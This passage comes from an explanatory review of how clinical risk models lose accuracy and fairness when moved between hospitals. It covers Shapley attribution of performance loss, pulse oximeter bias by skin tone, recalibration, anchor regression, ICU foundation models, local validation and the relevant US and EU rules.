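How much of a loss a team attributes to each cause can depend on which cause it considers first. In the reweighting example, the team changed the case mix first, which accounted for 0.065 of the loss and left 0.048 for the higher death rate. If the team had instead started by applying the new hospital's death rates to the original mix of patients, the Brier score would have risen from 0.080 to 0.096. The death rate would then account for only 0.016 of the loss and case mix for 0.097.

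The Shapley value, a method from game theory, deals with this by averaging over every possible order:

contribution of a cause = average over all orders of (performance with the cause added − performance just before)

In the example, case mix contributes (0.065 + 0.097)/2 = 0.081 and the death rate contributes (0.048 + 0.016)/2 = 0.032. The two add up to the full loss of 0.113.

In *Explaining medical AI performance disparities across sites with confounder Shapley value analysis*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2021) applied this to models that detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) on chest X-rays. They trained one model each at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Stanford, and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, then tested each model at the other two sites. To explain a drop in AUROC, they put five factors in random order and resampled the external X-rays to match the training site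 on the first factor, then on the first two, and so on. They recorded the change in AUROC at each step and averaged each factor's changes over many random orders.

| Trained at | Tested at | Loss of AUROC | Due to X-ray view | Due to other findings | Unexplained | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | Boston | 0.147 | 0.053 | 0.028 | 0.059 | 60% |
| NIH | Stanford | 0.135 | 0.034 | 0.006 | 0.094 | 30% |
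| Stanford | NIH | 0.045 | 0.000 | 0.016 | 0.029 | 36% |
| Boston | NIH | 0.051 | 0.000 | 0.016 | 0.034 | 33% |
| Stanford | Boston | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.031 | 3% |
| Boston | Stanford | 0.059 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.058 | 2% |

The measured factors explained up to 60% of a loss, but only 27% on average and almost none of the loss between Boston and Stanford. Age, sex and image size hardly mattered. The X-ray view, such as whether the beam passed from front to back or from the side, mattered most for the NIH model.

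Differences in how each site produced its labels may account for some of the unexplained loss. Wu and colleagues also lacked data on race, income and most details of the equipment for at least some of the sites. The explained part of the loss is hard to interpret because the "other findings" used for matching included pneumothorax itself, so matching changed how common the outcome was as well as which other conditions the patients had.

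In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) used Shapley values with classifier-based weights on eICU. They trained a mortality model on four Midwestern hospitals and tested it on 250 patients from four Southern ones. Models usually transfer well between eICU regions, so the researchers created a known problem by removing some older patients from the training hospitals. The Brier score rose by 0.0366, of which the method attributed 0.0108 (29.5%) to age. Adding older patients to the training data reduced the rise by 36.6%, which was better than retraining on all the available data from both regions. Because the researchers planted the age difference, the test shows that the method can identify a known cause but doesn't show that age is a major reason why real hospitals differ.

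The method also needs an assumption about which variables affect which, and the data often can't settle this. Zhang, Singh and colleagues give an example in which a model has the same loss in two situations. In one, a predictor affects the outcome and the predictor's average has changed. In the other, the outcome affects the predictor and the outcome's average has changed. An analyst who assumes the wrong direction will therefore blame the wrong variable.

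### When a subgroup gap does and does not suggest unfairness

The cause also matters when judging a gap between patient groups. Pfohl and colleagues separate four simple ways groups can differ. The last two columns of the table describe the best possible model that doesn't use group membership as an input.

| Case | How the groups differ | Example | Equally well calibrated? | Equal error rates? |
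|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | In their traits, but the same traits mean the same risk | One group is older | Yes | Generally not |
| Outcome shift | In their risk, even with the same traits | One group has worse follow-up care, which the data don't show | Generally not | Generally not |
| Label shift | In how common the disease is, but it looks the same in both | Sepsis is more common in one group | Generally not | Yes |
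| Presentation shift | In how the disease looks, though it is equally common | Sepsis causes fever less often in one group | Generally not | Generally not |

Even the best model has equal error rates in only one of the four cases, so unequal error rates alone are not evidence of unfairness.

Equal error rates do not show that a model is fair. Under label shift, where groups differ only in how common the condition is, any model that does not use group membership has equal error rates, even if it is inaccurate. A model that flagged patients at random, for example, would miss the same share of cases in both groups. Error rates can also look equal because doctors overlooked some cases.

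Adding group membership as an input makes the best model well calibrated for both groups in all four cases. But it generally makes the groups' error rates unequal under label shift, the one case where they would otherwise be equal.

Pfohl and colleagues suggest finding out which case applies by comparing a model's performance on a group with its performance on the whole population, reweighted to resemble the group. If the gap disappears after matching on traits, covariate shift is a likely explanation; if it disappears after matching on the outcome, label shift is. If neither removes the gap, the cause is probably one of the other two cases or a mixture. The test on traits can't identify the cause when traits almost reveal which group a patient belongs to, because the gap then disappears whatever the cause.

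The same four cases can also describe differences between hospitals. Differences in case mix are a covariate shift, and differences in how often the outcome occurs can be a label shift. Differences in treatment policy can produce an outcome shift, and differences in equipment can produce a presentation shift. Pfohl and colleagues tested their framework on simulated data and California census records, so their results don't show which case is most common in hospitals.

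### Pulse oximeters, an error that differs by race

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and uses light to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. It tends to read too high in people with darker skin. An arterial blood gas test is more accurate but requires blood from an artery, so staff use it less often. When a patient has both readings, researchers can measure the oximeter's error.

Wong, Charpignon and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements*, compared pulse oximeter readings with arterial oxygen saturation in 87,971 hospital encounters from MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV, eICU and two health systems in Atlanta. Hidden hypoxemia, in which the oximeter reads 88% or more but arterial saturation is below 88%, occurred in 6.8% of Black patients, 6.0% of Hispanic patients, 4.9% of White patients and 4.8% of Asian patients.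 White patients had a 5% risk of hidden hypoxemia at a reading of 94%, while Black patients had the same risk at a reading of 97%.

The direction of this error is well established. *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, a systematic review, found inaccuracies related to ethnicity in 17 of 18 retrospective studies, and most were readings that were too high in groups likely to have darker skin. The size of the gap is less certain, partly because doctors decide who gets a blood gas test. In the data from Wong, Charpignon and colleagues, White patients had the test in 5.6% of encounters and Black patients in 2.8%, despite similar scores for heart and lung failure.

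Pooling the databases also mixes gaps within hospitals with differences between hospitals. *BOLD* (Matos, Struja and colleagues, 2024) contains 49,099 paired readings from MIMIC and eICU, only 4,783 of them from Black patients. Most of the 26,032 Black patients in the larger study must therefore have come from Atlanta, while most of the White patients came from MIMIC and eICU. If oximeters or testing habits differed in Atlanta, that would have affected the comparison. A team can use BOLD to repeat the comparison within individual eICU hospitals, although many will have too few Black patients.

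A prediction model receives only the oximeter reading, not the patient's true oxygen saturation. *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* calculates that at a reading of 94%, about 14% of Black patients and 7% of White patients have a true saturation below 88%. A model that treats the same reading as equivalent in both groups will tend to underestimate the risk for Black patients. But the severity scores that Sarkar and colleagues tested overestimated deaths among Black patients, so oximeter error can't explain that gap, and other errors must have outweighed its effect.

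Subtracting a fixed amount from Black patients' readings would not solve the problem, because the errors also vary more in Black patients than in White patients (a standard deviation of 4.48 points compared with 3.80). If a correction removed each group's average overestimate, assumed to be 1.16 points in Black patients and 0.44 in White patients, about 9% of Black patients and 6% of White patients with a corrected reading of 94% would still have hidden hypoxemia. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) also concludes that no single correction factor would solve the problem.

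A model may still use information about race even if race isn't one of its inputs. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, report that models can learn a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

Oximeter error could also affect treatment, and therefore the outcomes that a model learns to predict. Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, estimated its effect on the use of breathing machines. They estimated that differences in oxygen readings changed Black patients' chance of receiving one by less than half a percentage point, but kept them on the machine 2.3 hours longer in eICU and 7.4 hours longer in MIMIC-IV.

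The duration estimates are weak evidence of harm from the device. The analysis included patients' true oxygen levels along with the oximeter's error, so part of the effect may come from real differences in illness. It also assumed that no unrecorded factor affects both oxygen levels and the other measurements, which is doubtful in patients with lung disease. The 95% interval for MIMIC-IV, 6.9 to 7.9 hours, looks too narrow for a sample that probably included only a few hundred Black patients.

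### What is still hard to establish

Hospitals often differ in several ways at once. A referral centre may have sicker patients, newer monitors, a different sepsis protocol and more nurses to take measurements. Comparing two hospitals that differ in all these ways can't show which difference worsened the model's performance. The same problem makes it hard to explain the Epic Sepsis Model's results at four health systems. A change at one hospital on a known date can be more informative. If a laboratory replaces an analyser in March and the model's calibration shifts that month while the patients stay much the same, the analyser is the likely cause. Outside researchers can't make this comparison with MIMIC-IV because they don't know the real dates precisely enough.

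Causal discovery algorithms need strong assumptions, such as that the data include every shared cause of the measured variables. Even when these assumptions hold, as Zhang, Singh and colleagues note, the algorithms may produce a set of possible causal graphs instead of one. The graph that Singh and colleagues produced for eICU is therefore better as a source of hypotheses than as evidence of what caused a model to fail.

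Public databases also seldom record staffing or budgets, and the data licence stops researchers from looking them up. A shortage of nurses can delay treatment and make measurements less frequent, and an analyst without staffing data could mistake these effects for local habits or policy. Hospitals that run an evaluation on their own records, as in CLIF, could add nurse numbers for each unit and month, the make of their oximeters, and the dates when they changed equipment.

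## Deciding what to do at a new hospital

A hospital rarely learns exactly why a model behaves differently there, but it still has to decide how to use it. It has five options, listed here by how much local data they need:

1. Use the model unchanged.
2. Keep the model's scores but move the alert threshold.
3. Recalibrate, which means correcting the predicted risks with one or two numbers estimated from local patients.
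4. Refit, which means re-estimating some or all of the model's weights, starting from the original ones.
5. Train a new model on local patients alone.

Even using the model unchanged requires some local data, because only the outcomes of the hospital's own patients can show whether it is good enough.

If staff time is the limit, a hospital can adjust the threshold without outcome data by running the model silently for a few weeks and picking the score that flags as many patients as its staff can see. But a hospital that wants to catch a given share of sepsis cases needs to know which patients had sepsis. A measured sensitivity of 60% has a margin of error of about ±10 percentage points with 100 cases and ±19 with 25. A hospital still needs to set its own threshold after fine-tuning the model locally, since the hospital systems that Wong and colleagues studied had all tuned the Epic Sepsis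 Model and still needed very different thresholds.

### Recalibrating the predicted risks

Recalibration takes the line that measures calibration and uses it as a correction:

log-odds of the corrected risk = a + b × log-odds of the original risk

The hospital estimates a and b together from its own patients. If it finds a = −0.7 and b = 0.8, the risks change as follows.

| Original risk | 2% | 10% | 50% | 80% |
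|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected risk | 2.2% | 7.9% | 33% | 60% |

As long as b is positive, a higher original risk always gives a higher corrected risk, so recalibration doesn't change the AUROC. For an alert that fires at a fixed risk, recalibration has the same effect as changing the threshold. A corrected risk of 10% corresponds to an original risk of 13%, so an alert set at 10% would now fire only for patients whose original risk was at least 13%. Recalibration makes more difference when doctors read the risk as a number.

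A small hospital may do better to fix b at 1 and estimate only a. The corrected odds could still be off by roughly a quarter with 100 deaths among 1,000 patients, and by about half with 25 deaths among 250.

Applying the same correction to every patient can also make the predicted risks less accurate for some of them. Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025), in *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, used records of 44,837 patients from three Dutch hospitals to predict who would return to intensive care or die within seven days of leaving it. They trained a model on data from two teaching hospitals and tested it on data from Amsterdam University Medical Center. The last column below shows the average risks they published after a single shift (a = −0.34, b = 1).

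| Amsterdam patients | Actual rate | Average predicted risk | After one common correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac surgery | 2.2% | 6.8% | 4.9% |
| All others | 9.2% | 9.3% | 6.8% |
| Everyone | 5.9% | 8.1% | 5.9% |

The correction makes the average predicted risk right overall, but it is still more than twice the actual rate for cardiac surgery patients. For the other patients, it was almost exactly right before the correction and is now too low.

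Correcting the two groups separately would work better and could also improve the ranking. The outside model's AUROC was 0.054 below the local model's overall, but only 0.014 below among cardiac surgery patients and 0.016 below among the others. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from ranking cardiac surgery patients too high relative to everyone else, and separate corrections would change that relative ranking. But each group would need enough events of its own, and a typical test set had 1,436 cardiac surgery patients, of whom only about 32 returned or died.

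Applying the same correction to every patient amounts to setting one new threshold for everyone. This may narrow or widen a racial gap in false negative rates, but it can't be tuned to each group. Correcting each group separately would require using race in the model, and false negative rates would usually still differ if the groups have different distributions of risk.

### Training a model for hospitals it has not seen

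Developers can also try to make a model transfer better before it reaches the new hospital. Londschien and colleagues tested one such method, anchor regression, on their nine intensive-care databases of 400,000 patients in total.

Ordinary regression looks for the smallest squared error over all the training data. Anchor regression adds a penalty if the predictions are too high on average in one database and too low in another:

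loss = sum over databases of n × [average squared error + (γ − 1) × (average error)²]

Here n is the number of observations in the database, and γ (gamma) sets the strength of the penalty. When γ is 1, the penalty disappears.

Suppose there are two databases of equal size. In both, model A has an average squared error of 1.05 and its errors average zero. Model B has an average squared error of 1.00, but its predictions are on average 0.2 too low in one database and 0.2 too high in the other. Ordinary regression would select B. Anchor regression with γ at 4 would select A, because B's loss per observation is 1.00 + 3 × 0.04 = 1.12, while A's is still 1.05.

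The reasoning is that a model that predicts too high in some databases and too low in others has probably picked up something local, such as how readily doctors prescribe vasopressors. In theory, the method limits the worst error at a new hospital that differs in the same ways that the training databases differ from one another, but more strongly. That guarantee assumes linear relationships, and it does not cover the version Londschien and colleagues also built for boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees.

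They predicted circulatory failure, acute kidney injury, and future levels of lactate and creatinine (a marker of kidney function). They tested on each of six databases in turn, training on the other five. They used Northwestern ICU, the Chinese children's database and the Zigong database only for testing, because they expected these three to differ most.

In predicting creatinine 24 hours ahead, the tree version reduced the squared error by about 1% on eICU, HiRID, MIMIC-III and Northwestern ICU, and by about 3% on the children's database. To put these small improvements in context, Londschien and colleagues also counted how many local patients a team would need to train an equally good model from scratch. With the best penalty, that number roughly doubled for several databases, including MIMIC-III with the tree version and eICU with the linear one. They conclude that the gains are largest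 for the databases least like the training data.

A hospital would probably gain less than this, because it would have to choose γ without seeing the results. Cross-validation on the training databases usually picked a value between 1 and 4, which was too small for the three most unusual databases. Some databases showed no gain. Anchor regression is therefore worth trying for an unusual hospital, but a typical one would probably gain little. The method has still done better than the five algorithms that Rockenschaub and colleagues tried.

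Zhang, Do and Lee (2026), in *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models*, tested a simpler change. A mixed-effects model gives each training hospital its own intercept. Nobody knows the intercept of a new hospital in advance, so the model uses the average there, much as ordinary regression does. The expected squared error at a new hospital has three parts:

error = error in the shared weights + variation between hospitals + variation between patients

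Only the first part can differ between the two methods. The mixed-effects model can estimate the shared weights more precisely because it accounts for the tendency of patients at the same hospital to have similar outcomes.

On eICU, the mixed-effects model reduced the squared error in predicting the logarithm of length of stay by 5%, from 0.560 to 0.532. But the researchers tested on only 626 stays, from the 20 hospitals whose average stay was furthest from the overall average, and trained on 813 stays from the next ten. Differences between hospitals accounted for 57% of the variation in the test set, compared with 3% in the full set of 206 hospitals. The mixed-effects model had lower error in all ten rounds of cross-validation, but every round used the same 626 test stays, so the ten results are not independent. The researchers call the analysis a stress test and warn against expecting a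 5% gain at a typical hospital.

Its simulations suggest that the gain shrinks quickly as data accumulate. With ten equal-sized hospitals, the mixed-effects model reduced the error by 12.5% when there were 50 training patients in total, but by only 0.7% when there were 1,000. Adding hospitals without adding patients also helped. Spreading a total of 200 patients over 40 hospitals instead of five lowered the mixed-effects model's error from 5.90 to 5.21. All of these results are for continuous outcomes such as length of stay, and it is still unknown whether a model of death or sepsis would benefit in the same way.

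### When local data are enough

To find out when a hospital should stop relying on outside data, Londschien and colleagues drew growing samples of local patients, starting with 25. They compared the outside model, a refitted version of it, and a model trained only on the local sample. To refit a tree model, they kept the questions each tree asks about a patient and changed only the values at the ends of its branches:

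new value = d × outside value + (1 − d) × local value

Cross-validation on the local patients set d, which lies between 0 and 1. This needs fewer patients than learning new questions does.

| Local patients | Best approach | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Very few | Outside model alone | So few patients add more noise than information |
| More, up to about 10,000 to 50,000 | Refit the outside model | Local data correct it, and outside data keep it stable |
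| Beyond that | Local data alone | Outside data no longer add anything |

The figures in the table are for AmsterdamUMCdb, eICU, HiRID, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. For these databases, a purely local model needed data from about 1,500 to 15,000 patients, depending on the outcome, to match the unchanged outside model. It needed fewer patients for the Salzburg database and the three unusual ones, and only about 100 for lactate or creatinine in the Chinese children's database.

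A hospital with 1,000 intensive-care patients a year would need at least ten years of records before it could ignore outside data, so for most hospitals refitting an existing model is a better choice than building one from scratch. The upper end of the range is rough, because some databases were too small and the researchers had to extrapolate the curves. The comparison also used overall error and AUPRC, so a hospital that refits a model still has to check its calibration and subgroup gaps.

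Dam and colleagues used a different method, a standard sample-size calculation, and found that their 52-variable model needed a similar number of patients, between 7,300 and 8,800.

A simpler model can reduce the amount of local data a hospital needs. In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) transferred models of death, length of stay and readmission between MIMIC-IV and a university hospital in Dresden. Local models generally performed better than transferred ones once there was enough local data. But low- and medium-complexity models, such as generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each variable, lost less performance when transferred and needed far fewer local patients. The study covered only two hospitals, so it can't show how often this holds. Still, a hospital with a few thousand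 patients should try a simple local model before it pays for a complex one from elsewhere.

### Foundation models for intensive care

A foundation model learns general patterns from a large body of records, usually by predicting hidden or future entries, and developers then adapt it to many tasks. This approach should suit a hospital with few recorded outcomes. Without tuning, the intensive-care models of 2025 and 2026 have had mixed results at new hospitals, but tuning on a little local data can improve them a great deal.

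*TWICE* (November 2026) trained a model on 127,332 patients at Mass General Brigham. The model simulates 50 possible futures for each patient and predicts the risk of an event as the share of those futures in which it occurs. On held-out patients from the same health system, its mean AUROC over 19 outcomes was 0.836, compared with 0.834 for the best conventional approach. Without retraining, it matched that approach on MIMIC-IV and did better on eICU, so it transferred at least as well, but this comparison doesn't show how much accuracy either one lost at the new hospitals. *TWICE* also did not map procedures, imaging orders or diagnoses from the public databases, so the model had less information there than at Mass General Brigham.

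In *PULSE-ICU*, Jang, Yoon and Lee (2025) trained a model on MIMIC-IV and tested it on eICU, HiRID and an older public dataset. Without tuning, its average AUROC was only about 0.65. On HiRID, tuning it with 1% of the labelled data, or roughly 300 stays, raised the AUROC to between 0.81 and 0.86. When tuned with 30% of the local data, the model did better than one trained from scratch on all of it, except on eICU, which has many more stays.

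*Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (Jagd, DeVries and Winther, 2025) found that pretraining helped most when there were fewer than 5,000 local stays. In its best-known result, a model was pretrained on eICU and MIMIC-IV, then tuned on MIMIC-III to predict death. Because MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV overlap, this was not a test at a new hospital. A fairer test pretrained the model on the two MIMIC databases and tuned it on eICU. With 1,000 eICU stays for tuning, the AUPRC was 0.28, compared with 0.21 for the same type of model trained from scratch. With 9,000 stays, it was 0.35 compared with 0.32.

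Burger, Chopard and colleagues (2025) trained ICareFM, the largest of these models, on 650,000 stays from the United States, Europe and China. In *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care*, they report that it transfers to unseen hospitals. According to Londschien and colleagues, it performed about as well at a new site as a model trained on several thousand local patients, and quadrupling the outside data helped about as much as doubling the local data.

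These results provide little evidence about subgroup gaps at new hospitals. Jang and colleagues and Jagd and colleagues don't compare patient groups in their main results, and the main figures for *TWICE* and ICareFM combine all patients. The lack of subgroup results matters most when tuning relies on very little data. For example, if 10% of a hospital's patients are Black, a sample of 300 stays includes about 30 stays by Black patients.

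An overall gain can hide a loss for some patients. *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model* reports a test of a US-trained model of general hospital records at an Italian hospital. The model explained 70.5% of the variation in length of stay, compared with 68.5% for a simple method based on counting codes, but the simple method did better in some departments, such as oncology and rehabilitation.

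### Should every hospital validate the model itself?

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that hospitals should validate models on their own patients before use and repeatedly afterwards. Wong and colleagues also recommend local validation for the Epic Sepsis Model, and note that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without it. The variation between hospitals described in earlier sections supports both recommendations.

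A new hospital may need to check a model more than once. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) followed models of sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals for several years. No model's AUROC changed significantly, but the calibration of the sepsis and delirium models shifted, which a hospital monitoring only AUROC would have missed. However, net benefit at the thresholds of interest did not change significantly, so not every shift in calibration calls for action. Staff of the software company Dedalus HealthCare led the study, so an independent check would be more convincing.

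The objections are mainly about cost and sample size. Dam and colleagues point out that adapting a model to each hospital takes time and money, and that hospitals with little data may not reach the performance they want by retraining. In *I Hope You Are Doing Well*, Amirfar (2026) writes from a safety-net hospital, which treats many patients who can't pay, and warns that AI could widen the divide between such hospitals and richer ones. Strictly requiring validation could widen it further if hospitals without analysts had to give up useful models.

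Sample size is the harder problem, because money can't solve it quickly. A unit with 300 stays a year and a death rate of 8% has 24 deaths. If a fifth of those who died were in a minority group, the unit has only about five deaths for estimating that group's false negative rate. A full local audit would cost a lot and show almost nothing about the gap between groups.

But a small hospital can detect a gross failure. If the model predicted 48 deaths and 24 occurred, chance is a very unlikely explanation. A sensible minimum is to compare predicted with observed deaths, count the alerts, and have a clinician review the missed cases. For subgroup gaps, the hospital can run the same code as similar hospitals, as in CLIF, and combine its results with theirs through partial pooling. The vendor or a regional partner could supply the analyst. This is less than advocates of full local validation want,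 but small hospitals would still be checking the model.

Many hospitals do less than the advocates recommend. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on local data and 44% had evaluated them for bias, which is about 40% and 29% of all the hospitals. Hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to evaluate models locally, which fits Amirfar's concern. The shares may have risen since 2023, and the survey doesn't show how well hospitals carried out their evaluations.

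### What the rules and guidelines ask

TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline published in 2024, recommends that researchers give the number and location of the centres in a study and report performance in key subgroups. It also recommends that they explain how they handled differences between hospitals and describe any recalibration for particular groups or settings. It doesn't set a minimum level of performance for models.

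In the United States, the rules depend partly on whether a model counts as a medical device, and not every prediction model does. For those that do, the Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance in January 2025 that recommends testing on patients similar to those the model is intended for and reporting results by subgroup. Under separate guidance, a manufacturer can get advance approval for planned changes to a model, including adapting it to individual sites.

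The US health department has two further sets of rules:

- A 2024 rule against discrimination applies to hospitals that receive federal funds. They must make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use race, sex, age or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. This duty falls on the hospital, even if a vendor built the model.
- Another 2024 rule requires developers of certified record systems to give users information about the predictive tools they supply, including where anyone has tested them externally. In December 2025 the department proposed removing this requirement, so a hospital is safer if it writes the same disclosures into its contract.

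Article 10 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a rule about geography. Developers of high-risk systems must use data that take into account the geographical and functional setting where the system will operate, as far as its purpose requires. A developer that trained only on Boston patients would have to consider whether those data are adequate for a hospital in Bucharest. But the article doesn't require a test at every hospital, and it doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as emergency triage, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

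### Choosing an option

The numbers of patients and events in this table are rough guides, and a hospital should set its own limits before it sees the results.

| What the local check shows | What to do | Local data needed | What it will not fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking, calibration and subgroup gaps are all acceptable | Use the model unchanged and check it again on a set schedule | About 100 outcome events, with at least 50 in each group for subgroup gaps | Later changes in patients or practice |
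| Staff can't handle the number of alerts | Raise the threshold | A few weeks of scores, without outcomes | The model will miss more cases |
| The model misses too many cases | Lower the threshold | About 100 cases | There will be more false alarms |
| Risks are too high or too low for nearly everyone, but ranking is good | Recalibrate | About 100 events | Ranking, and errors that differ by group |
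| Risks are right for one group and wrong for another | Find the cause, then consider separate corrections | About 100 events in each group | Unequal false negative rates that come from different distributions of risk |
| Ranking is well below that of a local reference model | Refit the outside model, and compare it with a simple local one | Hundreds to thousands of patients | Measurement errors and missing variables |
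| Ranking is poor and the hospital has more than 10,000 patients | Train a local model, and keep it only if it beats the refitted one | 10,000 to 50,000 patients | Small groups may still have too few events |
| There are too few outcomes to judge | Compare total predicted and observed events, and pool results with similar hospitals | One or two years of records | Any firm conclusion about that hospital's own subgroup gaps |
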